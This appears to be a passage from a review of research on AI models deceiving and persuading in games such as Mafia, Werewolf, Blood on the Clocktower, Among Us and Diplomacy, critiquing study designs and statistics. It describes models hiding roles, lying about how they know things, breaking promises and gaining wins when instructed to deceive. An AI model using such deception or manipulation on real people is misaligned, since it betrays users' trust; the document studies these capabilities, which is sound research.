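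The human games came from a collection of 44, with 460 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Kao and colleagues left out 16 games in which people failed to vote or had technical problems. The human players were therefore paid recruits, not necessarily experienced at Mafia.

The judge read each game several times, first up to the end of day one, then up to the end of day two, and so on. The table shows how often at least one of its two guesses was right. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

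| Transcript up to | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 11 of 35 (31.4%) | 13 of 28 (46.4%) |
| Day 2 | 18 of 35 (51.4%) | 16 of 28 (57.1%) |
| Day 3 | 22 of 32 (68.8%) | 17 of 23 (73.9%) |
| Day 4 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 of 8 (62.5%) |
| All transcripts | 58 of 111 (52.3%) | 51 of 87 (58.6%) |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |

The judge correctly named both mafia players in 8.1% of the model transcripts and 12.6% of the human ones, compared with 2.2% and 2.6%, respectively, for random guessing. Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people in this kind of game, regardless of the game day.

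### How firm the gap is

The gap of 6.3 percentage points is well within sampling error. The margin of error would be about 14 points if all 198 transcripts were independent. But they are repeated readings of only 63 games, and a judge that picks the wrong players on day one may well stay wrong on day two. If each game counted only once, the margin would be about 25 points. The true margin lies between these figures, and even at 14 points the data are compatible with people hiding better than GPT-4o. A study would need roughly 950 independent games of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a gap this small.

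The result also does not hold on every day. On day four, the judge found the mafia more often in the model games than in the human ones. That reversal is based on 17 games and could itself be due to chance, but it contradicts the claim of consistency. On day one, the judge scored 31.4% on the model games, below the 37.8% expected from random guessing, although Kao and colleagues write that it always beat chance.

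Part of the gap comes from the number of players, because a random guess is more likely to be right in a smaller game. Every model game had ten players, while the human games averaged 9.5 and some had only seven. The judge beat random guessing by 14.5 points in the model games and 18.3 in the human games, so accounting for chance reduces the gap to less than four points.

The model transcripts are also many times longer. Kao and colleagues considered whether this length had overwhelmed the judge, but rejected the idea because the judge's accuracy rose with each day it read, which suggested to them that more text helped.

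However, later transcripts also show who voted for whom and who died at night, and the mafia do not kill their own members. A judge that ignored the conversation and only ruled out the players killed at night would find at least one of the mafia in about 42% of ten-player games by day two, 46% by day three and 52% by day four. The actual judge did better than that, but the votes may also have helped it, so its rising accuracy doesn't show that it coped with the longer transcripts. Researchers could test this by having a program shorten both sets of transcripts to the same number of words.

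GPT-4o also played the bystanders in its games, so the mafia had to blend in with players who wrote the same way. In one game, the judge accused a bystander called Ronny of redirecting suspicion towards others, which the judge considered typical of the mafia. Kao and colleagues see this mistake as evidence that the mafia imitated bystanders well. It could equally mean that GPT-4o's bystanders sound like mafia. A human group, in which everybody writes differently, might notice a GPT-4o player at once.

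### What a model can judge

In a game with known roles, anyone can check whether the judge named the right players. But Kao and colleagues did not have people read the transcripts, so they did not test whether transcripts that fool a model would also fool a person. The judge's mistakes give some reason to doubt that they would. In one game it named Elliot and River as the two mafia, partly because Elliot had accused and voted against River. Mafia partners rarely do that, and Elliot was a bystander. A human reader might not have made this mistake, in which case it is weak evidence of how well the second mafia player had hidden.

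Having people read the same transcripts would not be easy, because an average model game would take about two hours to read, compared with less than two minutes for an average human game. A person playing among the models would have had only two and a half minutes of discussion each day to read the models' messages and reply.

A judge can also be right for reasons unrelated to lying. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, studied 5,404 speeches from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf between 12 language models. They found that a simple text classifier could tell special roles on the villagers' side, such as the seer, from ordinary villagers with 89.8% accuracy. Both groups are on the same side, so the classifier cannot have been detecting which side was lying. It may have detected differences in what the roles have to talk about, since a seer, unlike an ordinary villager,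 has inspections to report.

To reduce this problem, the researchers compared only ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers. They showed each of five judge models two labelled examples from each side, then gave them 480 single speeches, half by wolves. The judges were right 60.8% to 70.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These figures are not comparable with those for Mafia, because the judge there had a whole transcript and needed to pick two players out of about ten.

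Wolves used more words that express certainty in their speeches than villagers did, but also more that express uncertainty, and fewer aggressive words. Three human raters, who did not know the roles, scored wolves higher than villagers on defending themselves at unnecessary length (by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 3) and on presenting themselves as fair or reliable (by 0.32 points). Wolves also seemed to use more emotional language, but nearly all of that difference came from one Chinese word, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence".

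These are signs of a role rather than of a lie, because nobody checked whether the speeches were true. A wolf knows who the other wolves are and a villager has to guess, so the two would probably talk differently even if the wolf never lied. The study also included no games between people, so it cannot show whether human wolves have the same habits.

### One person among six agents

In mixed games, people and agents try to hide their roles from each other. For *The Stackelberg Speaker*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 volunteers who each played five games of Werewolf with six agents. Ten volunteers had played before, four knew the rules but had never played, and two were new to the game. Each game had two werewolves, a seer, a guardian who could protect one player a night, and three villagers.

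The researchers drew the agents at random from six types. ReAct and ReCon rely on instructions to a language model, while SLA and LSPO also have a trained component that chooses their strategy. The other two types are ReAct and LSPO with an additional model, the refiner, which rewrites their speeches to make them more persuasive.

| Player | Win rate | Votes received per game | Votes received from the person |
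|---|---|---|---|
| LSPO with refiner | 44.1% | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| LSPO | 41.3% | 1.83 | 0.54 |
| Person | 40.0% | 2.06 | – |
| SLA | 39.0% | 2.01 | 0.70 |
| ReAct with refiner | 28.8% | 2.34 | 1.08 |
| ReCon | 23.1% | 2.56 | 1.17 |
| ReAct | 20.7% | 3.21 | 1.58 |

In Zhang and colleagues' study, the best agents and the people did about equally well. The researchers write that their best agent surpassed the human players, but it led by only four percentage points. The margin of error on that difference is about 15 points, because the people played 80 games, winning 32, and each type of agent filled about 80 seats. The people's lead over ReAct and ReCon is probably real.

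Random role assignment could also account for most of those four points. In the same study's agent-only games, werewolves won 67% to 84% of the time and villagers 18% to 29%. With random roles, the people would have been werewolves in about 23 of their 80 games. Four more games as a werewolf would have raised their expected win rate by nearly three points.

The votes are also not split by role, so they cannot be used to judge who hid better. An agent that rarely receives votes may be a well-hidden werewolf or a villager everybody trusts.

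The vote averages are also hard to reconcile with the rules. If all six types appeared equally often, the last column implies that the person cast about 5.5 votes per game. But a seven-player game has at most two votes if somebody dies every night and the group removes somebody at every vote. The guardian can prolong a game by protecting players successfully, but hardly by that much. The averages may combine votes against several copies of the same agent. If so, they are not comparable with the person's 2.06, which always refers to one seat. The ranking of the agents is probably more reliable than their comparison with people.

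### What being outnumbered does

Each game had one person and six agents, so the games did not test how well a person hides a role from other people. Each agent had to hide its role from five other agents and one person, so most of the votes it could attract came from agents. The total number of votes therefore measures hiding from agents more than hiding from people.

The lone person's messages may also have stood out, because all six agents used the same underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents may have voted against the person for sounding different, regardless of role, or they may have found short, informal messages harder to analyse, which would have helped the person. The study doesn't separate these effects.

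Win rates are even less informative here, because all the players on a side win or lose together. A human villager can identify both werewolves and still lose if five other players vote with someone else. A human werewolf can play badly and still win because their agent partner survives. The 20 games in which He and colleagues had one person play with seven models have the same weakness.

Keeping the focus on a single player while changing the other players is a better way to study the effect. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) did this with 160 people in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, placing a single player among six agents in some games and among six people in others. They report that their agents won about as often as average human players, both as teammates and as opponents. This suggests that the agents' results did not depend entirely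 on playing among other agents.

The people in those games knew which players were agents, and this may have made them more suspicious or more careless. In an ordinary group, silence at the wrong moment can look suspicious, but players in these games spoke in turn. Kao and colleagues argue that turn-taking may favour agents, since they never have to decide when to speak or interrupt an argument.

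### Teams of agents against teams of people

*Multi-agent KTO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made each side all people or all agents, which avoided the problem of a lone person playing among agents. Its agent, MaKTO, learned from 331 games in which 17 experienced players wrote down the reasons for their decisions, and then from games against a range of other models. Its training material included advice on how a werewolf can pose as the seer. The 14 people who played against it had each played more than 1,000 games.

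In these nine-player games, three werewolves faced six villagers, including those with special roles:

| Werewolves | Villagers | Games the werewolves won |
|---|---|---|
| MaKTO | People | 7 of 10 |
| People | MaKTO | 5 of 10 |

This is the most direct evidence that agents can hide a role from a group of experienced people. But with only ten games in each row, the true win rate could be from about 35% to 93% for MaKTO's werewolves and 19% to 81% for the human ones, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment also had no series with people on both sides, so it is unclear how often three human werewolves would have beaten the same six human villagers.

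Another weakness of the design is that each side was either all people or all programs, so a villager who realised that three players were programs could have guessed that they were the werewolves. Ye and colleagues tested how likely this was by asking each person to judge whether each of the other players was human. The people had not been told beforehand that programs would take part. They were right about MaKTO only 48.9% of the time, compared with 76.6% for GPT-4o, so MaKTO's style probably did little to reveal that it was a program.

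Passing for a person is a different skill from hiding a role, since a werewolf can sound human and still reveal its role. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a game about identity alone, in which an AI impersonates someone the other players know as a friend. After the games, the researchers asked players whether they had suspected an AI, and only then revealed that one had taken part. The same question would help Werewolf studies separate players who distrusted what a speaker said from players who distrusted the speaker for seeming like a machine, because an innocent villager can also sound like one.

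Ye and colleagues also ran 30 games with two to seven people and a mixture of agents in the other seats. MaKTO won 61.8% of its games, with a reported uncertainty of 8.3 percentage points, and the people won 54% on average. This setup is closer to an ordinary mixed group, but the win rates combine games played on both sides, so they don't isolate how well players hid their roles.

### Mixed games in Avalon and Among Us

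In Avalon, a hidden minority tries to sabotage missions, and players vote on who takes part. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (2019) reports 2,189 games that people played with DeepRole, an agent that neither wrote nor read messages. The people knew which player it was. In groups with four people, a player did better with DeepRole as a teammate than with another person, whichever side they were on. DeepRole could disguise its role only through its votes and its actions on missions, so hiding a role in Avalon does not always require talking.

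Later Avalon studies included conversation. *Strategist* (2024) describes 40 games in which one of ten graduate students played with five agents, but only ten of the games allowed talk. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) describes games with three people and three agents. The agents were always on the good side, so the games tested how well people could hide an evil role from a group that included agents.

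The people in that study did not know that agents were playing. The researchers ran two groups at once in a computer lab so that everybody appeared to be in the same game, and they delayed the agents' messages by five to seven seconds to imitate typing. Hiding the agents avoids the suspicion that people would have if they were told an agent was playing.

In Among Us, impostors secretly kill members of a ship's crew. Park and colleagues cite the developer Tim Shaw, who reported that his Among Us agent, which used ChatGPT for conversation, had begun winning consistently as either impostor or crew member. Shaw was describing his own program and gave neither the number of games nor a comparison with human impostors, so his report adds little to the experiments.

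### What games between models can show

Researchers can use games between models to study how agents hide their roles and which agents hide them better against a given opponent. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) reduces Mafia to a final discussion between a mafia player, a detective and a villager, and scores deception, detection and disclosure separately over 100 games for each pairing. In a sample game, the detective investigated the mafia player at night and then warned the villager about them. The villager thought the mafia player's questions were a natural reaction, and the group arrested the detective. The mafia can thus win because the detective explains the evidence badly, regardless of how well the mafia player lies.

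Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, had AI models play Blood on the Clocktower, a more elaborate relative of Werewolf. A hidden evil team, led by the Demon, tries to kill the good players before they execute the Demon. In each of the 386 games, copies of one model played the good team and copies of another played the evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, rated about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released that February.

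Elo ratings predict results from the difference *d* between two players:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 430 points corresponds to winning about 92% of games. The rating covers play on both teams, so some of the lead may come from finding evil players rather than hiding among good ones.

In one of Patel's examples, Astra's Demon hid its role by making a true accusation and lying about how it knew. It claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that receives information about who might be evil. An evil teammate, whose power did not require them to stay alive, suggested that the Demon accuse them. The good team, played by Claude Opus 5.5, executed the teammate, and a good player whose role reveals the identity of executed players confirmed the accusation. The Demon became the most trusted player and won.

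In another game, Claude Opus 4.6's good team had correctly identified the Demon. An evil player, who would become the new Demon if the old one died, joined the call for the execution. She added that if the game continued afterwards, the group should execute the player who claimed to be the Saint. Executing the real Saint makes the evil team win immediately. The Saint, confident that the game would end, called this a fair deal. The evil player hid her role by appearing honest, and used that appearance to secure a vote for the next day.

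Older and weaker models play differently. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text-based games of Among Us with Meta's model Llama 3.2. Of the utterances they classified as deceptive, 91.2% were vague or evasive, 2.2% stated something false, and 0.7% withheld relevant facts. Deceptive talk was more frequent in games with more ejections, but neither its amount nor its type reliably predicted who won.

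The number of impostors mattered far more. Impostors also won most of the games, so a high win rate in this game is poor evidence of skilful lying. Google's Gemini labelled the utterances. On a sample of 50, its deception labels matched those of the two human coders in 86% of cases, while the coders agreed with each other in 73%. This supports the labels as descriptions of wording but not as evidence of lying, because an innocent player who saw nothing will also sound vague.

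Players in text-only games can't hide a role through how they move around and act. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) put models into a version of Among Us built in Minecraft, where they had to move around as well as talk. The clearest difference between successful and unsuccessful impostors was how much they behaved like ordinary crew members, for instance by pretending to work on a task. Some impostors, though, did well mainly by making false statements. Changing an agent's memory, planning or instructions also changed its win rate even when the underlying model stayed the same, so such results describe the whole agent and not just its model.

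### Why beating models is not the same as fooling people

Patel's 430-point gap between Astra and Opus 4.6 doesn't show how either model compares with an average human player. Astra could be much better than Opus 4.6 and still be easy for experienced players to catch, or Opus 4.6 could already have been good enough to fool most of them.

How well a model plays these games also depends on its opponent. In Ye and colleagues' tournament between models, GPT-4o beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 66% of their games. But against the smaller GPT-4o mini, Claude won 77% of its games and GPT-4o won only 56%. With about 100 games per pairing, this reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. So the ranking of two models may also change when they play against people.

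One reason may be that models have predictable habits. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 play 100 games of rock-paper-scissors, it correctly reasoned each time that it should choose at random, but then chose rock too often. An opponent who always played paper would have an advantage. An agent that trains or competes mainly against models can learn to exploit such habits, which people may not share.

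Zhang and colleagues trained their refiner in a way that makes this a particular concern. Before each speech, a language model writes three replies that it would like to hear from the next player and three that it would not. The refiner then receives a reward for each candidate speech:

reward = Σ log P(desired reply) − Σ log P(undesired reply)

Another language model supplies these probabilities, so the refiner learns what persuades a model. The researchers report that the refiner's speeches tended to become longer during training. A model can process a longer speech easily, but a person may lose patience or wonder why the speaker is explaining so much.

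The refiner may still have helped against people. When it rewrote the agents' speeches, the volunteers' average number of votes fell by about 30% for both ReAct (from 1.58 to 1.08) and LSPO (from 0.54 to 0.39). This is only weak evidence that skills learned from models can carry over to people, because the votes are not split by role and the averages are hard to interpret.

In Ye and colleagues' tests, two agents won about equally often against models, but people recognised one as a program much more often than the other. The agent that combined a language model with a separately trained decision policy won 55.0% of its games and was recognised 76.1% of the time. The agent trained directly on the experts' games won 54.6% and was recognised 53.0% of the time. These recognition rates don't measure how often people identified a werewolf, but a person who has spotted a program may treat everything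 it says with more suspicion.

Milkowski and Weninger call for games in which people and agents play together. If some of the models that Patel rated also played with people, researchers could place people and models on the same scale. To measure concealment, they would also need to balance the numbers of people and agents, record each player's role, and privately ask every player after each discussion whom they suspected. They could then calculate separate suspicion gaps for people hiding from people, people hiding from agents, agents hiding from people, and agents hiding from each other.

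## How much talk contributes to winning

Win rates are a poor measure of persuasion in Diplomacy, just as they are of concealment in Werewolf. A Diplomacy player who persuades nobody can still win by giving good orders. To separate the effects of talk and orders, researchers have to change what players can say while keeping the rest of the game the same, or at least compare players who talk differently in similar positions.

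### Cicero's lead over people

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran. They don't define a win, but games typically stopped after 14 movement turns, or seven game years, so a win probably means finishing with the most supply centres rather than reaching 18. Cicero filled most of the player slots, but if it had been no better than the people, it would still have won 20 or more games only about 1% of the time.

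The table gives the average number of supply centres at the end of the game. It compares people and Cicero playing the same power, because some powers are easier to play than others.

| Power | People | Cicero | Cicero's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
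| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 | 5.8 |

Russia starts with four centres and every other power with three. Cicero finished with more centres on average than it started with, whichever power it played, while people did so only when playing France, Germany or Italy. With all seven powers weighted equally, Cicero averaged 6.0 centres at the end and people 3.3.

Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people keep up with Cicero when they play a power that needs careful coordination of fleets and armies, such as Italy, and fall behind when they play one with little coast, such as Austria. Turkey doesn't fit this explanation well, since it also needs both fleets and armies. The averages for single powers are also uncertain, because people played most powers only about ten times and a few early defeats could change an average considerably.

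Persuasion probably explains little of Cicero's lead. By the earlier estimates, a copy of Cicero changed no more of a person's moves over a game than another person did, so for persuasion to explain the lead, Cicero would have had to gain far more from each changed move than people did. However, the estimates leave out long alliances, so Cicero's messages may still have helped it in other ways.

### Restricting what Cicero can say

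To test the value of talk more directly, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero. In each game, they chose three powers at random and let them exchange messages, while the other four played in silence. The three that could talk used one of these kinds of message, with 60 games for each:

- **Full language:** Cicero wrote as it normally does.
- **Moves only:** a message got through only if the parser found a game action in it.
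- **Random messages:** each message came from an earlier game. It matched the sender's power, the recipient's power and the year, but had nothing to do with the current position.

Each game lasted 14 movement turns. In the example that the researchers give of a game record, France, Germany and Turkey could talk and finished with 4, 10 and 9 centres. The four silent powers had 11 between them. A single result like this could be due to the powers involved, so the researchers fitted a regression to all the games:

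centres at the end = baseline + effect of the power + effect of the kind of message

The baseline was Russia, the median power, with random messages. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres (95% interval 2.0 to 3.6). Messages that contained only moves were the best kind, and they added 0.2 centres over random messages (−0.5 to 0.9). Full language did no better, so the greetings, sympathy and talk of friendship in Cicero's messages brought its copies no measurable benefit. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins through tactics.

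For games among copies of Cicero, this is good evidence that the content of messages matters much less than which power a player is assigned. Content could still have an effect, because the interval allows a gain of 0.9 centres. That is nearly a fifth of the average player's 4.9 centres (34 centres shared among seven players).

The design also gave talk little chance to help. Each power that could talk had two possible partners instead of six, and partners could be as far apart as France and Turkey. All the players used the same planning system, so they could probably predict one another fairly well without messages. In the 24 games with people, copies of Cicero also rarely acted on one another's suggestions.

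The more serious limit is that no people played in the 180 games. Messages that have no effect on a copy of Cicero might persuade or irritate a person. The value of talk depends on the listener. In Bakhtin and colleagues' tests, extra messages helped Cicero against agents that imitated people but hardly at all against copies of itself.

Wongkamjan and colleagues planned a further experiment in which Cicero would play people but send only messages about moves. This is the right test, but they proposed only five to ten games, which is too few to detect anything but a very large effect. If Cicero normally wins about 83% of the time, it could still win only six games in ten by chance.

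### Talk in games with people

Gu and colleagues came closer to such a test in their 12 games with Pholus, the adviser program that shows people what Cicero would do. They assigned the advice at random, which makes the comparison fairer because talkative players could not choose their setting. Players with advice on both moves and messages gained the most centres. Advice on moves alone was associated with a slight gain, and advice on messages alone with worse results.

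The effects were small, and players seldom sent the suggested messages as written. Novices accepted 6.3% of them and experienced players 3.4%, a total of roughly 190 messages, although players also sent reworded versions of others. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the effect of reading Cicero's messages than of sending them. Cicero won eight of the 12 games while filling about half the places, only two more wins than expected if it were no better than the other players.

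In one of these games, a single message helped Italy keep Warsaw, which it had captured from Russia and expected to lose the following turn. When Russia asked about the attack, Pholus suggested replies that feigned ignorance or shifted the blame. The player ignored these suggestions and instead asked Turkey for support in holding Warsaw, and Turkey agreed.

Talk can also matter more when the rules make agreements binding. Kramár and colleagues' agents gained a large advantage from contracts that guaranteed what the partner would do, whereas a message from Cicero only makes a move more or less likely.

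O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, found that talk had a large effect even without binding agreements. They designed a four-player conquest game with a small map and secret objectives, in which players see only the territory near their own and can send troops to help one another. They made planning simpler than in Diplomacy, which they argue is so complex that planning matters more than talk.

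In tests from 162 starting positions, language models won 22.2% of the time when they could negotiate normally and 12.3% when they could not negotiate at all. The other three players could still talk to one another, so the drop measures the effect of being the only player left out, not what would happen if nobody could talk. The models' win rate rose to 30.9% when the researchers instructed them to bargain harder, and to 32.7% when the instructions were to deceive where necessary.

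People also played 82 of these games, each against three models. They won 41.5%, about as often as the best model, while a mixed group of models won 22.0% from the same starting positions. People made more counteroffers than the mixed group and rarely promised to send troops. Tougher bargaining may have helped them, but they may also have planned their attacks better.

### Which messages go with success

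The largest body of evidence on talk comes from games played only by people. Li and colleagues studied 4,000 such games on webDiplomacy. They used a language model to label the messages for eight negotiation tactics, then compared each player's use of a tactic with the centres they gained or lost in the same year. They then repeated the analysis, adjusting for how much each player wrote.

| Tactic | Correlation with centres gained | Coefficient after allowing for amount of talk |
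|---|---|---|
| Discussing moves | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Building rapport | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Sharing information about other players | 0.18 | −0.15 |
| Giving reasons | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Apologising | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Paying compliments | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Reassuring | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Sharing personal thoughts | 0.13 | −0.05 |

In the first column, all eight tactics have a weak positive correlation with centres gained. The strongest accounts for less than 6% of the variation.

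It is also unclear what causes what. Players who wrote more sentences used every tactic more, with a correlation of at least 0.83 for each. A player who is doing well has more units and therefore more moves to discuss. A keen or experienced player may both write more and plan better, in which case the writing may not have gained them any centres.

The results change after controlling for the amount of talk, as the last column shows. Among players who wrote about equally much, those who discussed moves and built rapport more gained more, while those who offered more reassurance gained slightly less. Li and colleagues' own coefficients don't support their conclusion that appeals to logic and credibility work best and that players distrust emotional appeals. Giving reasons has a negative coefficient, and building rapport, which they class as emotional, has the second-largest positive one. But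 these tactics rise and fall together too closely for a regression to separate their effects reliably, so the signs deserve little weight.

The researchers also compared eventual winners with losers who held the same number of centres at the time. With five centres, winners scored about 20 on a yearly count of negotiation activity and losers about 12.5. With six, the figures were 17.9 and 11.2. Winners therefore did not talk more just because they had more units. But the comparison doesn't control for skill or effort, and the pattern was not consistent throughout the game. With three centres, losers were more active, though that difference could be due to chance.

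Li and colleagues give an example in which talk seems to have led directly to attacks. Turkey admitted betraying Russia earlier and offered a new alliance. It suggested that Russia attack Warsaw or Moscow from Galicia and Ukraine, and use its army in Budapest to support another army's move from Rumania to Serbia. Russia gave all these orders, and Turkey supported the attack on Moscow.

The researchers call this successful persuasion, but they had no record of what Russia had planned beforehand. Russia had asked Turkey to support a move into Moscow from St Petersburg, so it was already interested in taking the city.

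### How models' messages differ from people's

Li and colleagues then asked whether language models negotiate as people do. They took 1,000 negotiation periods from the human games and had each of three models reply to a player's last message. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, the 24-billion-parameter Magistral, and a version of Llama trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. All three were small even by the standards of 2025.

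Of the three models, Magistral used the eight tactics most like people did. The model trained on reasoning differed most from people, particularly in how it discussed moves and shared information. All three models offered less reassurance and made fewer personal remarks than people did. People also joked, teased, hedged and admitted uncertainty, while the models tended to write confident proposals and stock phrases about working together.

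The shortfall is uncertain for two reasons. The labelling model agreed least with human experts on what counts as a personal thought. The researchers also recorded only whether a tactic appeared in a negotiation period, then divided by the number of sentences, so a model that offers reassurance once in a four-sentence reply scores lower than a person who offers it in a single sentence.

Li and colleagues next trained the models on 18,420 messages from periods in which human players had gained centres. This brought the models' style somewhat closer to people's, though gaps in reassurance and personal thoughts remained. They did not test the models in live games, so nobody knows whether the training would have won them more centres. Their regression gives no reason to expect that closing the remaining gaps would help much, since reassurance and personal thoughts were associated with slightly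 smaller gains for a given amount of talk.

### Thirteen language models in Diplomacy

*Democratizing Diplomacy*, which appeared at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, describes a benchmark of 13 general-purpose models in complete games with negotiation. The tested model always plays France, and six copies of Devstral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, play the other powers. Each model plays 20 games, which last until 1925 at most. Its score in a game is

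score = years survived + supply centres + years left when it wins

The last term is zero for a model that doesn't win. France, for example, scores 28 if it survives to 1925 with only its three starting centres. The preprint of *Democratizing Diplomacy* lists average scores for twelve models, from 29.4 for Google's Gemma 3 12B to 41.2 for OpenAI's o3. Models that people prefer in Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers, generally scored higher, with a correlation of 0.65. General ability therefore predicts success fairly well, but more able models could score higher because they give better orders, write better messages, or both.

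The separate persuasion test counted how often other powers stopped listing the speaker as an enemy. Its only persuaders were Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 mini. None of them is among the twelve models with listed scores, so the published results can't show whether better persuaders won more. The test also used a different model, Mistral Small, as the listener, and began from a single position in which all the other powers opposed the speaker.

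To measure reliability, the researchers had GPT-4o identify the promises in eight games per model and judge whether the next orders kept them. The resulting rates can be compared with the scores for four models. The rates for Qwen3 and Mistral Small are estimates based on the published rates for each type of promise.

| Model | Average score | Promises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 40.6 | 51% |
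| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 | 35% |
| Qwen3 | 35.4 or 31.6, depending on the version | about 44% |
| Mistral Small | 31.1 | about 46% |

The two highest-scoring models had the highest and lowest rates of broken promises, so these results give no sign that breaking promises helps or hurts. Kimi K2 promised joint attacks more often, and all four models usually broke those promises. But even with Gemini 2.5 Flash's mix of promises, Kimi K2 would have broken about 48% of them.

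Some of these breaches were probably mistakes. The judge counted a failure to give promised support as a broken promise, and the models broke 66% to 76% of their promises of support. The game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and the models had particular trouble with support orders. A model may have meant to help an ally but written the order wrongly.

Better orders can win games. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to discourage units from standing still, Devstral Small's wins as France rose from three in ten games to nine in ten. The new instructions were mainly about attacks and support, though a more aggressive player may also negotiate differently.

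Talk can decide a game between models too. In one game, o3, playing Russia, demanded Constantinople from Kimi K2, playing Turkey, in return for a ceasefire. Kimi K2 gave up the city, although it could have defended itself. Russia took Constantinople, moved on to Ankara and had eliminated Turkey by autumn 1905.

In the benchmark's one direct comparison of play with and without talk, o3 and Kimi K2 each played France again with no messages. o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi K2 without talk, but only 0.65 more with it. Other powers had rated their relations with o3 much more favourably, so the researchers suggest that good relations made it reluctant to attack its allies. Chance is at least as good an explanation, because the published significance levels imply a margin of error of about five points on the change in o3's lead.

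## Why Cicero persuaded people less than people did

About nine in ten of Cicero's suggestions to people failed, compared with about four in five of people's suggestions to one another. Wongkamjan and colleagues measured this gap but ran no experiment to find its cause. Part of it may come from the persuasion formula, which does not count a suggestion as successful if the recipient had already planned the move. Six other explanations are plausible, and several could be true at once: Cicero's words did not match its moves, its talk built little rapport, people recognised it as a machine, it was usually ahead, it sent too many messages, or its language model was too weak.

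These explanations differ in when the gap should appear. On the first turn, nobody has broken a promise, proved a loyal ally or taken the lead, and people have had little time to work out which players are programs. If any of these factors caused the gap, it should start small and grow. A weak language model or too many messages would make Cicero less persuasive from the start. The published success rates cover whole games, so they cannot show whether the gap grew. The original records could, but in all 24 games combined, people tried to persuade one another only about 13 times per turn, so researchers would have to pool several turns or run more games.

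### Words that did not match its moves

Jonathan May told Lee that Cicero's messages do not reflect what it is doing. If he is right, people who relied on its messages would not have received the support it promised and would have stopped listening to it.

Cicero's low rate of broken commitments counts against broken promises as the explanation. The detector flagged 0.76% of its messages to people, compared with 1.5% of messages between people. Its 53 detected breaches were spread over roughly 270 pairings of a person with a copy of Cicero, so at least about four fifths of the pairings had none. Suppose Cicero had been as persuasive as a person in those pairings and had failed every time in the rest. With about the same number of attempts in each pairing, its overall success rate would still have been about 17%, well above the actual 10.9%. Broken promises could explain the whole gap only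 if people blamed every copy for what one copy had done, which would require them to recognise the copies as the same program.

A message can also be unreliable without breaking a promise, if it misdescribes the game. Bakhtin and colleagues report that experts checked Cicero's unfiltered messages for 126 positions and found 87% consistent with the state of the game. In a separate test, the filters caught 83% of nonsensical messages. If both figures held in the 24 games, each person would have received two or three mistaken messages per game among about 100 from Cicero. This estimate is rough, partly because the experts had chosen the 126 positions for being interesting. Bakhtin and colleagues expected even occasional mistakes to hurt Cicero, because a confused player might ask for an explanation, which could lead to further mistakes, or might work with somebody else.

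Cicero's replanning may be a bigger reason. It recalculates its plan after every message, so it could suggest that a German fleet go to Sweden and a few minutes later suggest Denmark. The fleet can carry out only one order, so at least one of the suggestions must fail, however convincing the messages are. Researchers could check for this by counting how often each speaker suggested conflicting moves to the same player within a turn.

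### Talk that built little rapport

Wongkamjan and colleagues say that Cicero's communication is transactional, while the best human players build alliances. A player who has helped a neighbour for several years of the game can ask for a risky favour and expect to get it. If this explains why Cicero persuaded people less, human players should persuade a particular partner more often the longer they work together, while Cicero's success rate should stay about the same.

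Cicero's design gives some reason to expect it to be less persuasive than people, because it did not account for how a message might affect a relationship later. Its plans contained orders but no instructions about tone, questions or reasons. Bakhtin and colleagues considered adding tone to the plans, but richer plans would have been harder to label in the training messages and harder for the planning system to choose. They also filtered out messages that strayed from the game, although small talk is one way people get to know each other.

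Cicero could sound friendly, but it lacked a plan for becoming another player's ally and staying one. For its first message in a game, the researchers showed the language model two openings written by experts as examples. One, from Austria to Germany, offered to keep the border regions clear and said that Austria always liked to see Germany doing well. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of messages, participants preferred the version written with such examples 73% of the time.

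A purely transactional approach can also work. In a test game against one of the researchers, Cicero, playing France, wanted Tunis, and Turkey refused to give it up. Cicero pointed out that Turkey could take Serbia and Rome instead. When Turkey called those targets impossible, Cicero described a sea route from Greece, and Turkey conceded that Cicero was right. Bakhtin and colleagues chose this conversation as an example of success, so it does not show how often such arguments worked.

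Wongkamjan and colleagues surveyed players after the games and received 42 responses:

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| I enjoy talking with the AIs | 14% | 52% |
| I was able to make plans with the AIs | 29% | 52% |
| I was able to make plans with other players | 33% | 31% |

Few people enjoyed talking with Cicero, as the rapport explanation predicts. But almost as large a share said they could make plans with Cicero as with other players. The answers differed mainly in how many people disagreed that they could make plans, and rapport may not have mattered to players who never found a way to work with Cicero.

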